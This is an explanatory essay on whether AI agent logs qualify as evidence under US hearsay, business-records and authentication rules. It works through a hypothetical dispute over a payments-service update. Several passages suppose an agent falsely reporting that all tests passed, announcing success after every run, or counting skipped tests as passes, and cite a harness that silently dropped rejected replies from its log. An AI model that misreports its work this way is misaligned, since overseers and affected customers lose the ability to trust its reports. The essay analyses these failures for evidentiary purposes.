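# Why signed attestations and routine self-kept records count as evidence, and whether AI agent logs qualify

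## Self-kept records and what it means for them to count as evidence

A self-kept record is an account of events by a participant who stands to gain or lose from its contents. Examples include a shopkeeper's ledger and a contractor's signed statement that the wiring is safe. Courts and auditors depend on such records and have developed reasons for trusting some of them despite that interest. AI agents now leave records of the same general kind. An agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness carries out the model's requests to use tools, such as a test runner or a deployment script, returns the results to the model, and usually writes the log. How far the older reasons apply to agent logs is unsettled, partly because some depend on the author being able to lose a licence or go to prison, and an agent can do neither.

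### The payments-service dispute

Suppose an online retailer assigns an agent to update its payments service, which charges customers' cards. The retailer is the agent's operator, and the developer is the separate firm that trained the model. The agent changes the code, runs the tests and deploys the result. In its final report, it tells the engineer in charge that all tests passed and that the update went live at 14:02. The harness saves a log of the run. A week later, several customers dispute their charges, claiming that the service billed them twice on the afternoon of the update. The retailer answers that the update was sound and produces the final report and the log to prove it.

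Four kinds of material bear on who is right.

| Material | Who writes it | What it contains here |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model, at the end of the run | "All tests passed"; live at 14:02 |
| Model's text during the run | The model, step by step; the harness saves it | Its plan and its reading of each result, perhaps a remark that one failing test has nothing to do with payments |
| Tool outputs | The test runner and deployment script; the harness files them | Counts of passes and failures; the script's own timestamp |
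| Independent records | Systems that neither the agent nor its harness controls | The bank's entry for each charge, with amount and time |

Even the tool outputs, which look like the best evidence in the log, depend on the harness that files them. A test runner has no stake in the charges, and the model did not write its count of failures, but anyone who opens the log a week later sees only what the harness saved. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of agent logs by author in much the same way, separating the agent's own narration, tool output filed by the harness, and material from outside the harness. It also audits sixteen agent frameworks, using a language model to read the source code and another vendor's model to check the verdicts, and finds that the harness is the only writer of the record in all sixteen.

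A log with a single writer can mislead without containing anything false. Dai and colleagues found this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without tampering with it. When a model sent three tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The entries it did save were accurate and in order. In the payments dispute, a gap like that could leave out the step that mattered.

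The bank's records do not have this problem. They can show whether the double charges began before or after 14:02, which matters a great deal to both sides, but not whether the tests passed, because the bank did not observe the tests.

### Hearsay

In a United States federal court, the company would first have to deal with the rule against hearsay. Rule 801 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 2025) defines hearsay as a statement made outside testimony at the current trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. A court must exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

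The purpose of the offer matters as much as the statement. The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules gives an example in its notes, which the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) reprints. General Motors had cancelled a dealer's franchise and offered customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters were not hearsay, because the point was that complaints had arrived, whether or not they were fair. The final report in the payments dispute can play either role. If the company offers it to prove that the tests passed, that is a hearsay use. If the company offers it only to explain why the engineer left the update running all afternoon, the report does its work even if every word of it was wrong. (The rule also assumes that a person made the statement, so text from a language model raises a difficulty of its own, which belongs with the law on machine output.)

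Dai and colleagues use the legal term "hearsay" for any record that rests on its writer's word alone. In court, whether a statement is hearsay depends partly on who offers it and why. A letter from a bystander with no interest in the case is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, but a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. So if a court treated the log as the company's own statement, the customers could use it against the company more easily than the company could use it in its own defence.

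Such statements are excluded because they usually lack the safeguards of testimony in court. According to the committee's notes in the United States Code, the value of testimony depends on the witness's perception, memory and narration. Some writers add sincerity, which the committee regarded as an aspect of the other three. Courts try to protect these by having witnesses testify under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. The committee considered cross-examination much more important than the oath, and the rules are moving further in that direction. At present, a witness's earlier, inconsistent statement can be used to prove what it asserts only if the witness gave it under penalty of perjury at a proceeding or deposition. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) ordered an amendment in April that drops this condition from December 1. The witness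 will still have to be in court and available for questioning about the statement.

A human engineer who wrote "all tests passed, live at 14:02" might have misread the screen, confused this run with the previous day's, or meant only the tests for the files she changed. She might also have lied because the release was late and her manager was waiting. Her interest in the outcome makes a lie more likely, and it also makes her less likely to double-check a result she was hoping for. If she testified, counsel could ask how many tests she skipped, whether she had edited any of them that morning, and whether the deployment began or finished at 14:02. The written sentence is the same in every one of these cases, and a reader who has only that sentence can't question her.

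That is a reason for caution with written records, but the committee did not think it justified refusing them. It observed that much evidence given without oath or cross-examination may be better than much that is given with both. When the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, it wrote, "only clear folly would dictate an across-the-board policy of doing without". The law therefore generally excludes such evidence but allows a long list of exceptions. The exception for business records is the one companies most naturally use for their own files.

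### Authentication, admissibility and weight

The company must also authenticate the log. Rule 901 requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party claims it is. For example, an engineer might testify that she copied the log from the harness's directory on the day of the update. The UNC School of Government tells North Carolina practitioners that this burden is very low. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 901 Commentary* notes that hearsay, privilege or the danger of prejudice may still keep an authentic item out.

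Courts disagree about what the low burden covers. *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) starts from a California murder case, People v. Walker, in which police had found photographs of handguns on the defendant's phone. The defence objected that nobody had shown the guns to be real, let alone that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court answered that the prosecution had properly authenticated the pictures as gun photos from the defendant's phone, which was all it had claimed they were. In Johnson's reading of the cases, most courts require evidence of every fact on which the item's relevance depends, such as that a photograph accurately depicts the scene. Johnson argues that the minority view, the one taken in Walker, is the better reading of the rule's text.

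If the company claims only that the payments log is the file the harness saved, under Johnson's reading it would have to support just that claim. A court on the majority side could ask for some evidence that the file reflects what happened during the run. Even then, the judge would decide only whether a jury could reasonably find the necessary facts, not whether the log is true.

A hash chain, a technique from computer security, is a stronger way to show that a file is the original, but it has the same limit. Each entry carries a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness's log and then made the harness write falsehoods as it ran. The chain still verified, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. Verification doesn't test whether the entries were true when they were written.

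Once an item is authentic and clear of the hearsay rule, the judge rules on its admissibility, meaning whether the jury may consider it at all. The bar for relevance is low, since Rule 401 requires only that the item have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The judge may still exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The jury then decides the item's weight, which is how much it should change the jury's beliefs, and the opposing side may attack its credibility. Courts have traditionally treated an author's self-interest as a matter of weight. According to the committee's notes, they have not treated the self-serving character of a business record as a reason to exclude it.

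So a ruling that the agent's log is admissible would settle rather little, because the jury could accept that the log is genuine and still give it almost no weight. Most people who read agent logs are not in court. An engineer deciding whether to reverse the update, or an insurer deciding whether to pay the customers, doesn't have to decide whether the log is admissible, only how much weight to give it.

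### The likelihood ratio

Weight has a standard measure. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that someone would make it if the fact were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the fact were false. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) gives the rule for using it, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

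The prior odds are a reader's odds on the fact before seeing the statement, and the posterior odds are the same reader's odds afterwards.

Suppose an investigator who has seen the customers' complaints thinks there is a 50% chance that all the tests passed, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that this agent reports "all tests passed" in 90 of every 100 runs where they did pass and in 30 of every 100 where they did not. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the report raises her odds to 3 to 1 and her probability to 75%. The report gives her some help, but few people would close the case at 75%.

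The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often the agent makes the claim after a failed run. If it did so in only 1 of every 100 failed runs, the ratio would be 90 and the investigator's estimate would rise to about 99%. If it did so in 90 of every 100, the ratio would be 1 and the report would not change her estimate. This is easy to miss when an agent is usually right. If 80% of a company's runs succeed, an agent that announces success after every run is correct 80% of the time, but its announcements give no information about which runs succeeded.

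The result also depends on the prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the same ratio of 3 gives posterior odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) works through an extreme case in which the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 101 and the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 505 million. The posterior odds are then about 1 to 5 million. A prosecutor who announced odds of 101 to 1 would have confused the likelihood ratio with the posterior odds.

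Ratios from several statements multiply only when the statements can go wrong independently. Suppose the model also wrote during the run that the tests passed. If it misread the test runner's output at noon, the same misreading probably produced the final report at 14:02. The earlier remark then adds almost nothing, and multiplying by 3 again to get 9 to 1 would overstate the evidence. A result from a separate test server run by someone else would add much more. This is the main reason for keeping the four kinds of material apart.

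A likelihood ratio also depends partly on the person who computes it. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) objects for this reason to the rule that evidence is relevant whenever its ratio differs from one, since the ratio depends on the fact-finder's prior beliefs. Two investigators with different views of how agents come to write "all tests passed" will get different ratios from the same sentence. Measured error rates can narrow that gap, and the forensic sciences have moved in this direction. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct one for interpreting evidence, and it also calls for methods that have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions. The Federal Rules don't require jurors to calculate a ratio, but the concept is still useful because it makes people consider how often the author would have written the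 same thing had it been false.

### Grounds for crediting a self-kept record

The traditional grounds for crediting an interested author can all be read as answers to that question. The author makes such entries routinely, or the business relies on them and would suffer from errors. The author has a duty to be accurate, has signed the statement, or faces a penalty if it is false. The statement may damage the person who made it, which is why admissions against interest are credited, or someone outside may have checked it. The following sections cover routine business records, machine output, admissions, signed certifications, professional seals and audit tests, then formal models, studies of human record keepers and measurements of AI agents.

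## Why courts accept routine business records

The business records exception began as a concession to small traders. A shopkeeper who sold on credit might have no evidence of a sale except his own book, and the common law held that no party should be able to make evidence for itself. The shop-book rule was a narrow exception to that principle. Halligan (1975), in *Exceptional Business Hearsay*, describes the eighteenth-century version, which covered only small claims. It required the trader to corroborate the book, a witness to swear an additional oath, and someone to show that the book had a good reputation. Even then, the book could prove goods sold on account but not a cash loan or a payment.

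New York courts began to admit such books in 1815, according to the New York Court of Appeals in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930). The trader had to show that he dealt regularly with the customer, that he kept honest and fair books, that he had delivered some of the goods, and that he had no clerk (presumably because a clerk could have testified). These conditions suited a shop run by its owner alone but worked badly for a firm in which a salesman took the order, a driver delivered it and a bookkeeper recorded it.

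*Admission of Business Records into Evidence* (Egan and Cunningham, 1992) sets out the broader common law exception that followed, which depended less on the trader's honesty than on how the entry was made. The entry had to be original and made in the routine of the business, near the time of the transaction, by someone who had personal knowledge of it or was relying on a report from someone who did. The party offering the record also had to show that both the recorder and the informant were unavailable to testify. For a large firm, this could mean tracking down a dozen people to prove one invoice.

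In 1927 a research committee of the Commonwealth Fund, under Professor Edmund Morgan, proposed a model statute to fix this. A judge would admit a record made in the regular course of business if the business regularly made such records at the time of the event or soon after. Everything else, including the writer's lack of personal knowledge, would affect only the record's weight. New York enacted the proposal verbatim in 1928, and Congress adopted it for the federal courts in 1936 with trivial changes. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence replaced the federal act in 1975.

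### What the rule requires

Rule 803(6) covers the records of any business, organisation, occupation or calling, whether or not it seeks a profit. Under the text that govinfo (2021) publishes, the party offering a record has to establish four things:

1. Someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time of the event, or passed on the information in it.
2. The organisation kept the record in the course of a regularly conducted activity.
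3. Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
4. The custodian of the records, or another qualified witness, vouches for the first three points in testimony or in a certificate.

The opposing party can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicate that it is untrustworthy.

The witness need not have seen the event. The Senate committee that considered the rule explained that a party would not even have to identify the person with first-hand knowledge, as long as the organisation regularly relied on such a person. It thought the company's programmer, or someone else who knew the record system, could testify about a computer printout. In the payments dispute, the retailer could call the engineer who maintains the harness as its witness, even if she was on holiday on the day of the update.

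The engineer might not have to appear in court. Until 2000, federal courts generally required this kind of witness to testify in person. Rule 902(11) now allows a written certification instead, provided that the retailer gives the customers reasonable notice before trial and lets them inspect both the log and the certificate. The engineer would be certifying how the log was made, not that the tests passed.

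Since a 2014 amendment, Rule 803(6) has expressly required the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. Most courts had already put that burden on the opponent, and the Advisory Committee considered the rule's basic requirements enough to establish a presumption of reliability. The opponent doesn't always need to introduce evidence. It can argue, for example, that the other side prepared the record with a lawsuit in mind and that the record favours that side. The *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (Arguello, 2023) does not include Rule 803(6) in its list of amendments that took effect in December 2023 and December 2024.

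With an agent log, this burden would fall on the people least able to meet it. The retailer has the harness's source code and the logs of every other run, but a customer disputing a forty-dollar charge has neither and won't hire an expert to look for gaps.

Gaps matter because Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly kept records of that kind of matter. The retailer might argue that no test failed because the log contains no failure. That inference is reliable only if the harness would have logged a failure. SWE-agent's log left out rejections, so someone reading it could have wrongly inferred that they never happened.

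### Systematic checking and habits of precision

The Advisory Committee's note in the United States Code gives four possible reasons why meeting these requirements makes a record reliable: systematic checking, habits of precision, businesses' experience of relying on their records, and a duty to be accurate. An agent log can have one of these without the others.

Checks catch mistakes and lies after someone has made an entry, as when a supervisor reviews the day's figures or the cash in the drawer doesn't match the till. So they don't depend on the writer's honesty, and a writer who expects a check has a reason to take care.

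Whether anyone checks an agent's log depends on the operator. If the retailer compares every final report with the saved test output and follows up each mismatch, it can describe that practice in court and deserves credit for it. But if its engineers open a log only when something has visibly gone wrong, nobody reads the logs of apparently successful runs, so a false "all tests passed" would go unnoticed.

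Agent logs are also harder to correct than ledgers. A bookkeeper who finds a wrong figure makes a correcting entry the next day. An engineer who edited a saved log would appear to be tampering with it, so finding an error helps only if she fixes the harness or files a note beside the log.

Habit is supposed to make clerks more reliable as they write. Someone who has weighed ten thousand loads of straw makes fewer mistakes than someone weighing a first load, and has less reason to invent a number. The harness easily meets the requirement of regularity because it logs every tool call. But its errors are regular too, so a program set to the wrong time zone misdates every entry, whereas a clerk who misreads a ticket gets only that entry wrong. An engineer who finds the error can easily correct it, but until then the entries all agree with one another, which can make them look more reliable than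 they are.

Regularity is much weaker evidence of accuracy for the sentences a model writes itself. A model may end every run with a report in the same format without being precise about anything. If an agent writes "all tests passed" after every run, whether or not they did, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The Advisory Committee had a related worry about the older statutes. It thought the phrase "regular course of business" had led courts to put too much emphasis on routine and repetition, so it chose "regularly conducted activity" to get closer to the basis of the exception.

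### Reliance by the business

An Illinois case shows why it matters that a business relies on its records. Sparks from a locomotive had burned a straw dealer's stock, and the dealer had to prove how much it had lost. Its clerks had weighed the straw, copied the weights from scale tickets onto stock sheets and thrown the tickets away. In *Chicago & Alton Railroad Co. v. American Strawboard Co.* (1901), the Illinois Supreme Court approved the use of the sheets because the dealer used them to control its inventory and needed them to be accurate. Halligan reads the case as requiring a business to rely on a record in managing its affairs, not merely to use it.

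Records are more trustworthy when a business relies on them, because errors cost the owner money. If the sheets had overstated the stock, the dealer would have promised straw it didn't have. Anyone keeping the sheets to track stock for sale also had no reason to inflate them for a lawsuit over a fire that had not yet happened.

John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise the New York Court of Appeals quoted at length, argued that courts should accept the records businesses rely on. "Courts must here cease to be pedantic and endeavor to be practical", he wrote. He reasoned that merchants and manufacturers stake their investments on entries they can't verify employee by employee, and that if the whole commercial world finds this safe, a judge has little basis for refusing the same entries.

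The argument supports only those contents of a record on which somebody actually relies. An agent log holds many kinds of content, and at a retailer like the one in the dispute, the position might look like this:

| Contents of the log | Daily use | Who would notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts (the units of text for which a model provider charges) | Checking the provider's bill | Finance staff, when the count and the invoice differ |
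| Test and deployment outputs | Debugging | An engineer who repeats the failing step |
| Final report | Deciding whether to move on to the next task | Often nobody, until something breaks |
| Complete archive of old runs | None, unless a dispute arises | The opposing party |

Among the entries in an AI agent's log, token counts have the best claim to be accepted as business records, because the provider and the retailer have opposite interests in the number and each can compare it with its own records. In *House v. Beak*, an 1892 Illinois case, a seller sued using its own books as evidence. The court relied on a similar check when it counted in the books' favour that the defendant had settled earlier accounts on the same bookkeeper's figures.

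Debugging gives somewhat weaker support. An engineer who works from a wrong test output wastes time and then has a strong reason to fix whatever produced it. But she mostly debugs runs that failed, so if a harness dropped failures from its log, she would have less to debug and might not notice.

The final report is the difficult case, because engineers may rely on it constantly. Reliance makes a record accurate only if someone discovers its errors and changes how the record is made. In an ordinary firm, the pressure to be accurate falls on the employee. *Forced Preservation* (Dore, 2010) quotes a federal appeals court, which reasoned that because businesses depend on their records, the employees who write them have "a strong motive to be accurate and none to be deceitful". The model that wrote the final report has no job to protect, so the retailer's losses affect later reports only if someone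 at the retailer or the developer uses them to change the instructions, the checks or the model.

### The duty to be accurate

*Johnson v. Lutz* is the leading case on duty. John Johnson died when his motorcycle and the defendants' truck collided at an intersection. The defendants offered a report that a policeman had filed at his station. The policeman had not seen the collision and had written down what people at the scene told him. Nothing showed whether they had seen it themselves or were repeating others.

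The New York Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion of the report, even though the state's new statute seemed to favour the defendants by making lack of personal knowledge a question of weight alone. The court reasoned that the legislature had wanted to spare businesses from calling every clerk who had a part in an account, not to admit whatever volunteers with no connection to the business might say. The bystanders had no duty to inform the policeman accurately, and his own duty could not make up for that.

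The federal rule follows the same principle. The Advisory Committee wrote that if an informant is outside the business, it is "of no avail" that someone else recorded the information with scrupulous accuracy. In New York, according to the New York Appellate Digest, everyone from the original informant to the person making the entry must now be acting in the regular course of business. Otherwise the outsider's statement needs its own exception, such as the one for admissions. Paul Rice wrote, in a treatise quoted by Egan and Cunningham, that the business record begins at the point where one person has both personal knowledge of the facts and a business duty to record or report them.

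Like the policeman, a harness can easily end up recording a statement from someone outside the business. Suppose a customer emails the retailer that the service charged her twice at 13:40, and the agent copies her message into its working notes. The harness preserves her exact words, but she had no duty to the retailer, so the log is no better evidence of a double charge than her email. The same goes for a claim the agent finds on a web page.

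What about the model's own statements? One could argue that the retailer assigned the agent to this work and instructed it to report accurately, so that its reports belong to the regular course of the business as much as an employee's do. The trouble is that the older cases use "duty" to mean an obligation that a person owes. An employee who falsifies an entry has broken one, and her employer can discipline her. An instruction in a prompt may well make the agent's reports more accurate, but that is a fact about the model which someone would have to measure, and calling the instruction a duty doesn't supply the measurement. (Whether a court would treat the model as an informant at all depends on the law on machine output.)

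People around the agent can have duties in the ordinary sense. If the retailer requires an engineer to examine the test results and approve each release in writing, her approval comes from someone with knowledge and a duty to be accurate. That makes her approval a far more conventional business record than the final report. Its value depends on whether she examined the results or just copied the agent's sentence.

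### Records made for a dispute

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a railway crossing collision in Massachusetts. The train's engineer gave an account of the accident but died before the trial. The railroad's trustees tried to use his account in their defence, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its exclusion. Under the 1936 act, the circumstances in which a record was made could affect its weight but not its admissibility. The Court held that this provision applied only to records that first met the act's other requirements. In the passage excerpted in Harvard's *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the Court contrasted accident reports with payrolls, accounts and bills of lading, which a railroad needs to operate. It said the reports' main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

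The appeals court had been blunter, describing the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark dissented, objecting that almost any grocer's account book would fail such a test. He had a point, because the grocer wants to be paid, and an exception that excluded every record with a motive behind it would exclude the account books courts created it for.

The Advisory Committee found no formula that would give good results in every case. Some courts had excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the side that commissioned it offered it as evidence, but admitted such a report when the opposing side offered it. Others had accepted accident reports that the law required. In *United States v. New York Foreign Trade Zone Operators Inc* (OpenJurist), a seaman said he had slipped on ice, and the ship's chief steward wrote an official report the next day,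 as statute and regulation required. The committee noted that such a report has a purpose apart from the later lawsuit. The rule therefore admits regular records by default and lets judges exclude untrustworthy ones. Harvard's *Accident Reports*, a short teaching note, applies this to a bus driver who fills in his company's standard form three hours after a crash. The form is routine, but he already knows that a dispute is likely and that he may be blamed.

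The time of writing therefore matters a good deal for agent logs. The harness saved its entries during the update, a week before anyone complained, so the customers' claims could not have influenced them. This is an advantage over the railway engineer's statement. If the retailer later asks the agent to explain what happened that afternoon, its answer lacks this advantage, even if the harness saves it in the same directory and format.

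A log that a company keeps solely for possible disputes falls in between. Its entries may predate any particular complaint, but nobody depends on them in the meantime, so the argument from reliance doesn't apply. The company also decides in advance what to save, and can do so with lawsuits in mind. A log that engineers use every morning is harder to shape this way, because leaving out the embarrassing entries would make it useless for finding faults.

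### The argument over email

Email raised a version of this problem long before AI agents did. Dore argues that ordinary business email has little of the support that the Advisory Committee described. Much of it replaces phone calls and casual conversations that nobody would once have written down. People write it informally, and nobody systematically checks it. When records were on paper, a company usually filed only what it considered important, whereas an email system stores every message automatically. Some courts have responded by requiring that the company, not just the employee, had a regular practice of making the record.

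Dore also argues that some emails are not kept in the course of business. Many companies delete email after a set period, sixty days in one of his examples, but they must suspend the deletion once they expect litigation. An email may therefore survive only because somebody threatened to sue, and in Dore's view the company has then kept it for the lawsuit. According to Dore, no court had addressed this argument as of 2010.

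As an argument about accuracy, the argument about retention seems weaker to me than the one about creation. A firm that relies on a delivery schedule for sixty days and then deletes it has still relied on it, and a later decision to preserve a copy can't change how carefully someone wrote the schedule. Dore's complaint is stronger as a reading of the word "kept" in the rule, or where the business never used the message at all.

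The Advisory Committee has also been less pessimistic than Dore about electronic records. In 2017 it narrowed a different exception, for old documents, because it feared a flood of unreliable electronic material. But it expected Rule 803(6) to remain available for many electronic documents, according to the notes reprinted by govinfo. This only partly answers Dore, because the committee was referring to reliable records and did not claim that casual email qualifies. A company still has to show that it made the particular message as part of a regular practice.

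The same two questions apply to agent logs. A harness saves everything automatically, so an entry's existence doesn't show that anyone thought it mattered. And if the retailer normally deletes logs after thirty days, the payments log may survive only because customers complained. The retailer's best answer would be evidence that its engineers used such logs during those thirty days.

### The evidence behind the reasons

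The four reasons are judicial assumptions about how offices work, and none comes with an error rate. The Advisory Committee wrote that the reliability of business records is "said variously to be supplied" by them, and it cited a treatise and a law review article. Wigmore's argument comes closer to evidence, because merchants who lose money on bad records have a reason to stop using them. Still, commercial trust shows only that records are accurate enough for commerce. A shop can tolerate a slightly wrong stock count, but the customers in the payments dispute need the record of one run on one afternoon to be accurate.

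Studies of record keepers can show how accurate routine human records are. Even if those records are accurate, that would not mean AI agent logs are too, since an employee's accuracy may come from training, fear of dismissal or pride in the work.

Courts can tolerate this uncertainty because admission is only the first step. Egan and Cunningham report that many courts lean towards admitting any record with some probative value, because they believe whoever decides the facts can usually recognise a self-serving record and discount it. Jurors can draw on some experience of shopkeepers and bus drivers to do that, but few have comparable experience of agents. The retailer could help jurors by having someone outside the team repeat the tests from fifty earlier runs, and counting how often the agent had wrongly reported that they all passed. Rule 803(6) doesn't require this count, and an engineer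 can complete the certificate without it.

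## How courts treat computer output and text written by a language model

The business records exception assumes that a person made the record, but programs write most of an agent log. US federal courts hold that a machine cannot be a declarant, the legal term for a person who makes a statement, so machine-generated data is not hearsay and needs no exception. Courts have not settled whether this also applies to a paragraph written by a language model, and the answer affects how closely a court would examine the agent's final report.

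### Why a machine is not a declarant

Judge Kozinski's opinion in *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerns a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States. Border Patrol agents had arrested him near the Mexican border in January 2003. He said he had still been in Mexico and the agents must have crossed the border in the dark. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest with a handheld GPS device, and the prosecution showed their location on a Google Earth satellite image marked with a digital tack.

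The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that neither the image nor the tack was hearsay. According to the summary in Justia's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the court reasoned that a satellite image, like a photograph, asserts nothing. The tack does assert that a spot lies at particular coordinates, but the program had placed it without human intervention. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so the tack was not a statement. For the same reason, admitting the evidence did not violate the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. Midpage's *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) lists earlier decisions on machine output and hearsay from the Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits.

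By contrast, the court said that a tack someone placed and labelled by hand would have been "classic hearsay", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). In the passage excerpted in vLex's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, the court compared such a tack to an X labelled "hidden treasure" on a paper map, which is an assertion by whoever drew the X.

Nobody at the trial had explained how the tack got onto the image. The judges took judicial notice that Google Earth had generated the tack, which means they accepted this without proof because sources of unquestionable accuracy established it. They could hardly do the same for a retailer's own harness, which isn't used all over the world as Google Earth is, so in the payments dispute the retailer would have to prove which entries came from software and which came from people.

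A log that is not hearsay may still be excluded. In *Lyngaas v. Curaden* (2021), a dentist sued over unsolicited fax advertisements and offered logs from a fax-broadcasting system to show how many had gone through. The trial court excluded the logs both as hearsay and for lack of authentication. The Sixth Circuit held that the logs were not hearsay, because the system had generated the data automatically, but it upheld the exclusion because the dentist had not authenticated them.

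Storing a person's words on a computer doesn't turn them into machine data. When a fax arrives, the receiving machine may print the time and the sender's number at the top, but a person wrote the letter itself, so the hearsay rule still applies to the letter.

A single entry in an agent log can mix the two. Courts that followed the reasoning of these cases would probably divide the material from the payments update as follows.

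| Material | Source of the assertion | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | Not hearsay if courts extend the machine cases to language models, which is unsettled |
| Model's text during the run | The model, sometimes repeating a person | The same, except that a customer's or engineer's words remain that person's statement |
| Tool outputs | The test runner and deployment script | Not hearsay; the retailer must show that the tools and the harness recorded the results accurately |
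| Independent records | The bank's systems and staff | Automatic charge entries are machine data; an employee's note is hearsay and needs an exception |

The table shows only whether the hearsay rule applies. Both the tool outputs and the final report could fall outside the rule, even though a test runner produces its output by counting failures and a model selects what to write about them in the report.

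### The ways a machine can be wrong

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should not end their inquiry once they conclude that a machine is not a declarant. A jury that accepts a machine's output as proof of a fact is trusting a source whose workings it can't see, even though the machine can't take an oath and has no sincerity to test. Roth therefore wanted courts to test machines for "black box dangers", the ways their design and operation can produce false or misleading output.

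Some machines are designed to give false output. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A designer can also introduce an error by accident, and a program that learns from data can acquire a rule nobody intended. Roth calls a machine "inarticulate" if its output is ambiguous or omits something the reader needs. Finally, a machine can analyse its data badly. In one New York murder case, two programs analysed the same DNA evidence and produced different conclusions about the defendant.

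An agent log can have each of these problems. SWE-agent's design left rejected replies out of its log. The time 14:02 in the final report might be when the deployment began or when it finished. An agent might also count a skipped test as a pass, which is an analytical error even if the test runner reported the skip correctly.

Roth proposes remedies other than an oath and cross-examination, including giving the other side access to the program before trial, testing it on new inputs, and telling the jury about its earlier errors and inconsistent results. In the payments dispute, the customers' expert could run the harness on a test that was bound to fail and check whether the log recorded the failure. That would reveal more than asking the engineer under oath whether she trusts the harness.

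In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that machines can malfunction and that people can tamper with them. It left those problems to the rules on authentication, but the defendant had not raised an authentication objection at trial. Whether those rules are an adequate safeguard depends on how much proof they require.

### Showing that a process is accurate

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate output by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of in court. The retailer's engineer could certify that the harness copies the test runner's output into the log unchanged, and explain how she checked.

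Even with the certificate, the customers could still dispute the log's contents. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) quotes the committee's earlier note on Rule 902(13), under which a certificate authenticating computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

Rule 901(b)(9) suits ordinary software fairly well. A deployment script that records the correct time on Monday should do so on Tuesday under the same conditions. Someone can test the script, examine its code and check whether anyone has changed it since.

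A language model doesn't offer the same assurance. It usually produces text by repeatedly choosing the next piece at random, weighted by probability, so the same model given the same test output can write a correct report one time and a false one the next. Turning off the random choice reduces this variation but may not eliminate it, because small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change the text.

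The retailer could measure how often the model's reports are correct, but Rule 901(b)(9) sets no minimum accuracy rate, and an overall rate can mislead. When most updates succeed, an engineer could truthfully certify a high rate for an agent that reports success after every run, even though its reports don't show which runs failed. A court would need the error rate for the failed runs alone, and a retailer whose updates rarely fail would have few of those to test.

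Rerunning the model can't establish what happened on the afternoon of the update either. Even if 19 of 20 reruns report a failure correctly, the original report could still have been wrong. The developer may also have withdrawn the version of the model that wrote it. The saved test output is better evidence, if the harness saved it accurately, because someone can compare it directly with the report.

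### The less a person does, the less hearsay law applies

If an engineer watches the run and types "all tests passed, live at 14:02" herself, the sentence is her statement, and the retailer needs an exception to the hearsay rule to use it as evidence, most likely the one for business records. If she writes rough notes and a model corrects the grammar, the statement is arguably still hers, as it would be if she had dictated it to a typist.

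If the agent writes the sentence and she approves it with a click, she has arguably adopted it as her own, so the hearsay rule would apply again even if she checked nothing. But if nobody reads the agent's report, the reasoning in *Lizarraga-Tirado* suggests that no person has made a statement, so the hearsay rule would not apply.

A retailer could even find it easier to get a report admitted if it removed the engineer from the process. But it would lose a witness who could say that she had examined the results, and it would still have to authenticate the report. Showing that a model produces accurate results might also be harder than showing that a company kept a record routinely. Still, if courts required little for authentication, the unread report would get less scrutiny than the engineer's note.

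Google Earth has only one correct place to put a tack for a given pair of coordinates, so a person who intervened could only introduce an error or a lie. An AI agent, however, chooses which tests to run, how to interpret a warning and which failures to mention. Having no person involved removes one source of error but leaves those choices unexamined.

### Data, testimony or expert opinion

The text of Rule 801 favours treating the agent's narrative as data, because the rule defines a statement as a person's assertion and a model is not a person. A court that took this view could assess the narrative's accuracy directly, without looking for a duty or motive that a model may not have. Measured error rates would then largely replace the cross-examination used to test a human witness's reliability.

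A model's final report differs from a thermometer reading, which depends on the temperature in a way that physics explains. Whether a model writes "all tests passed" depends on the test output, its instructions, the earlier text in the run and its training. Classifying that sentence as data doesn't show that the test output had much influence on it.

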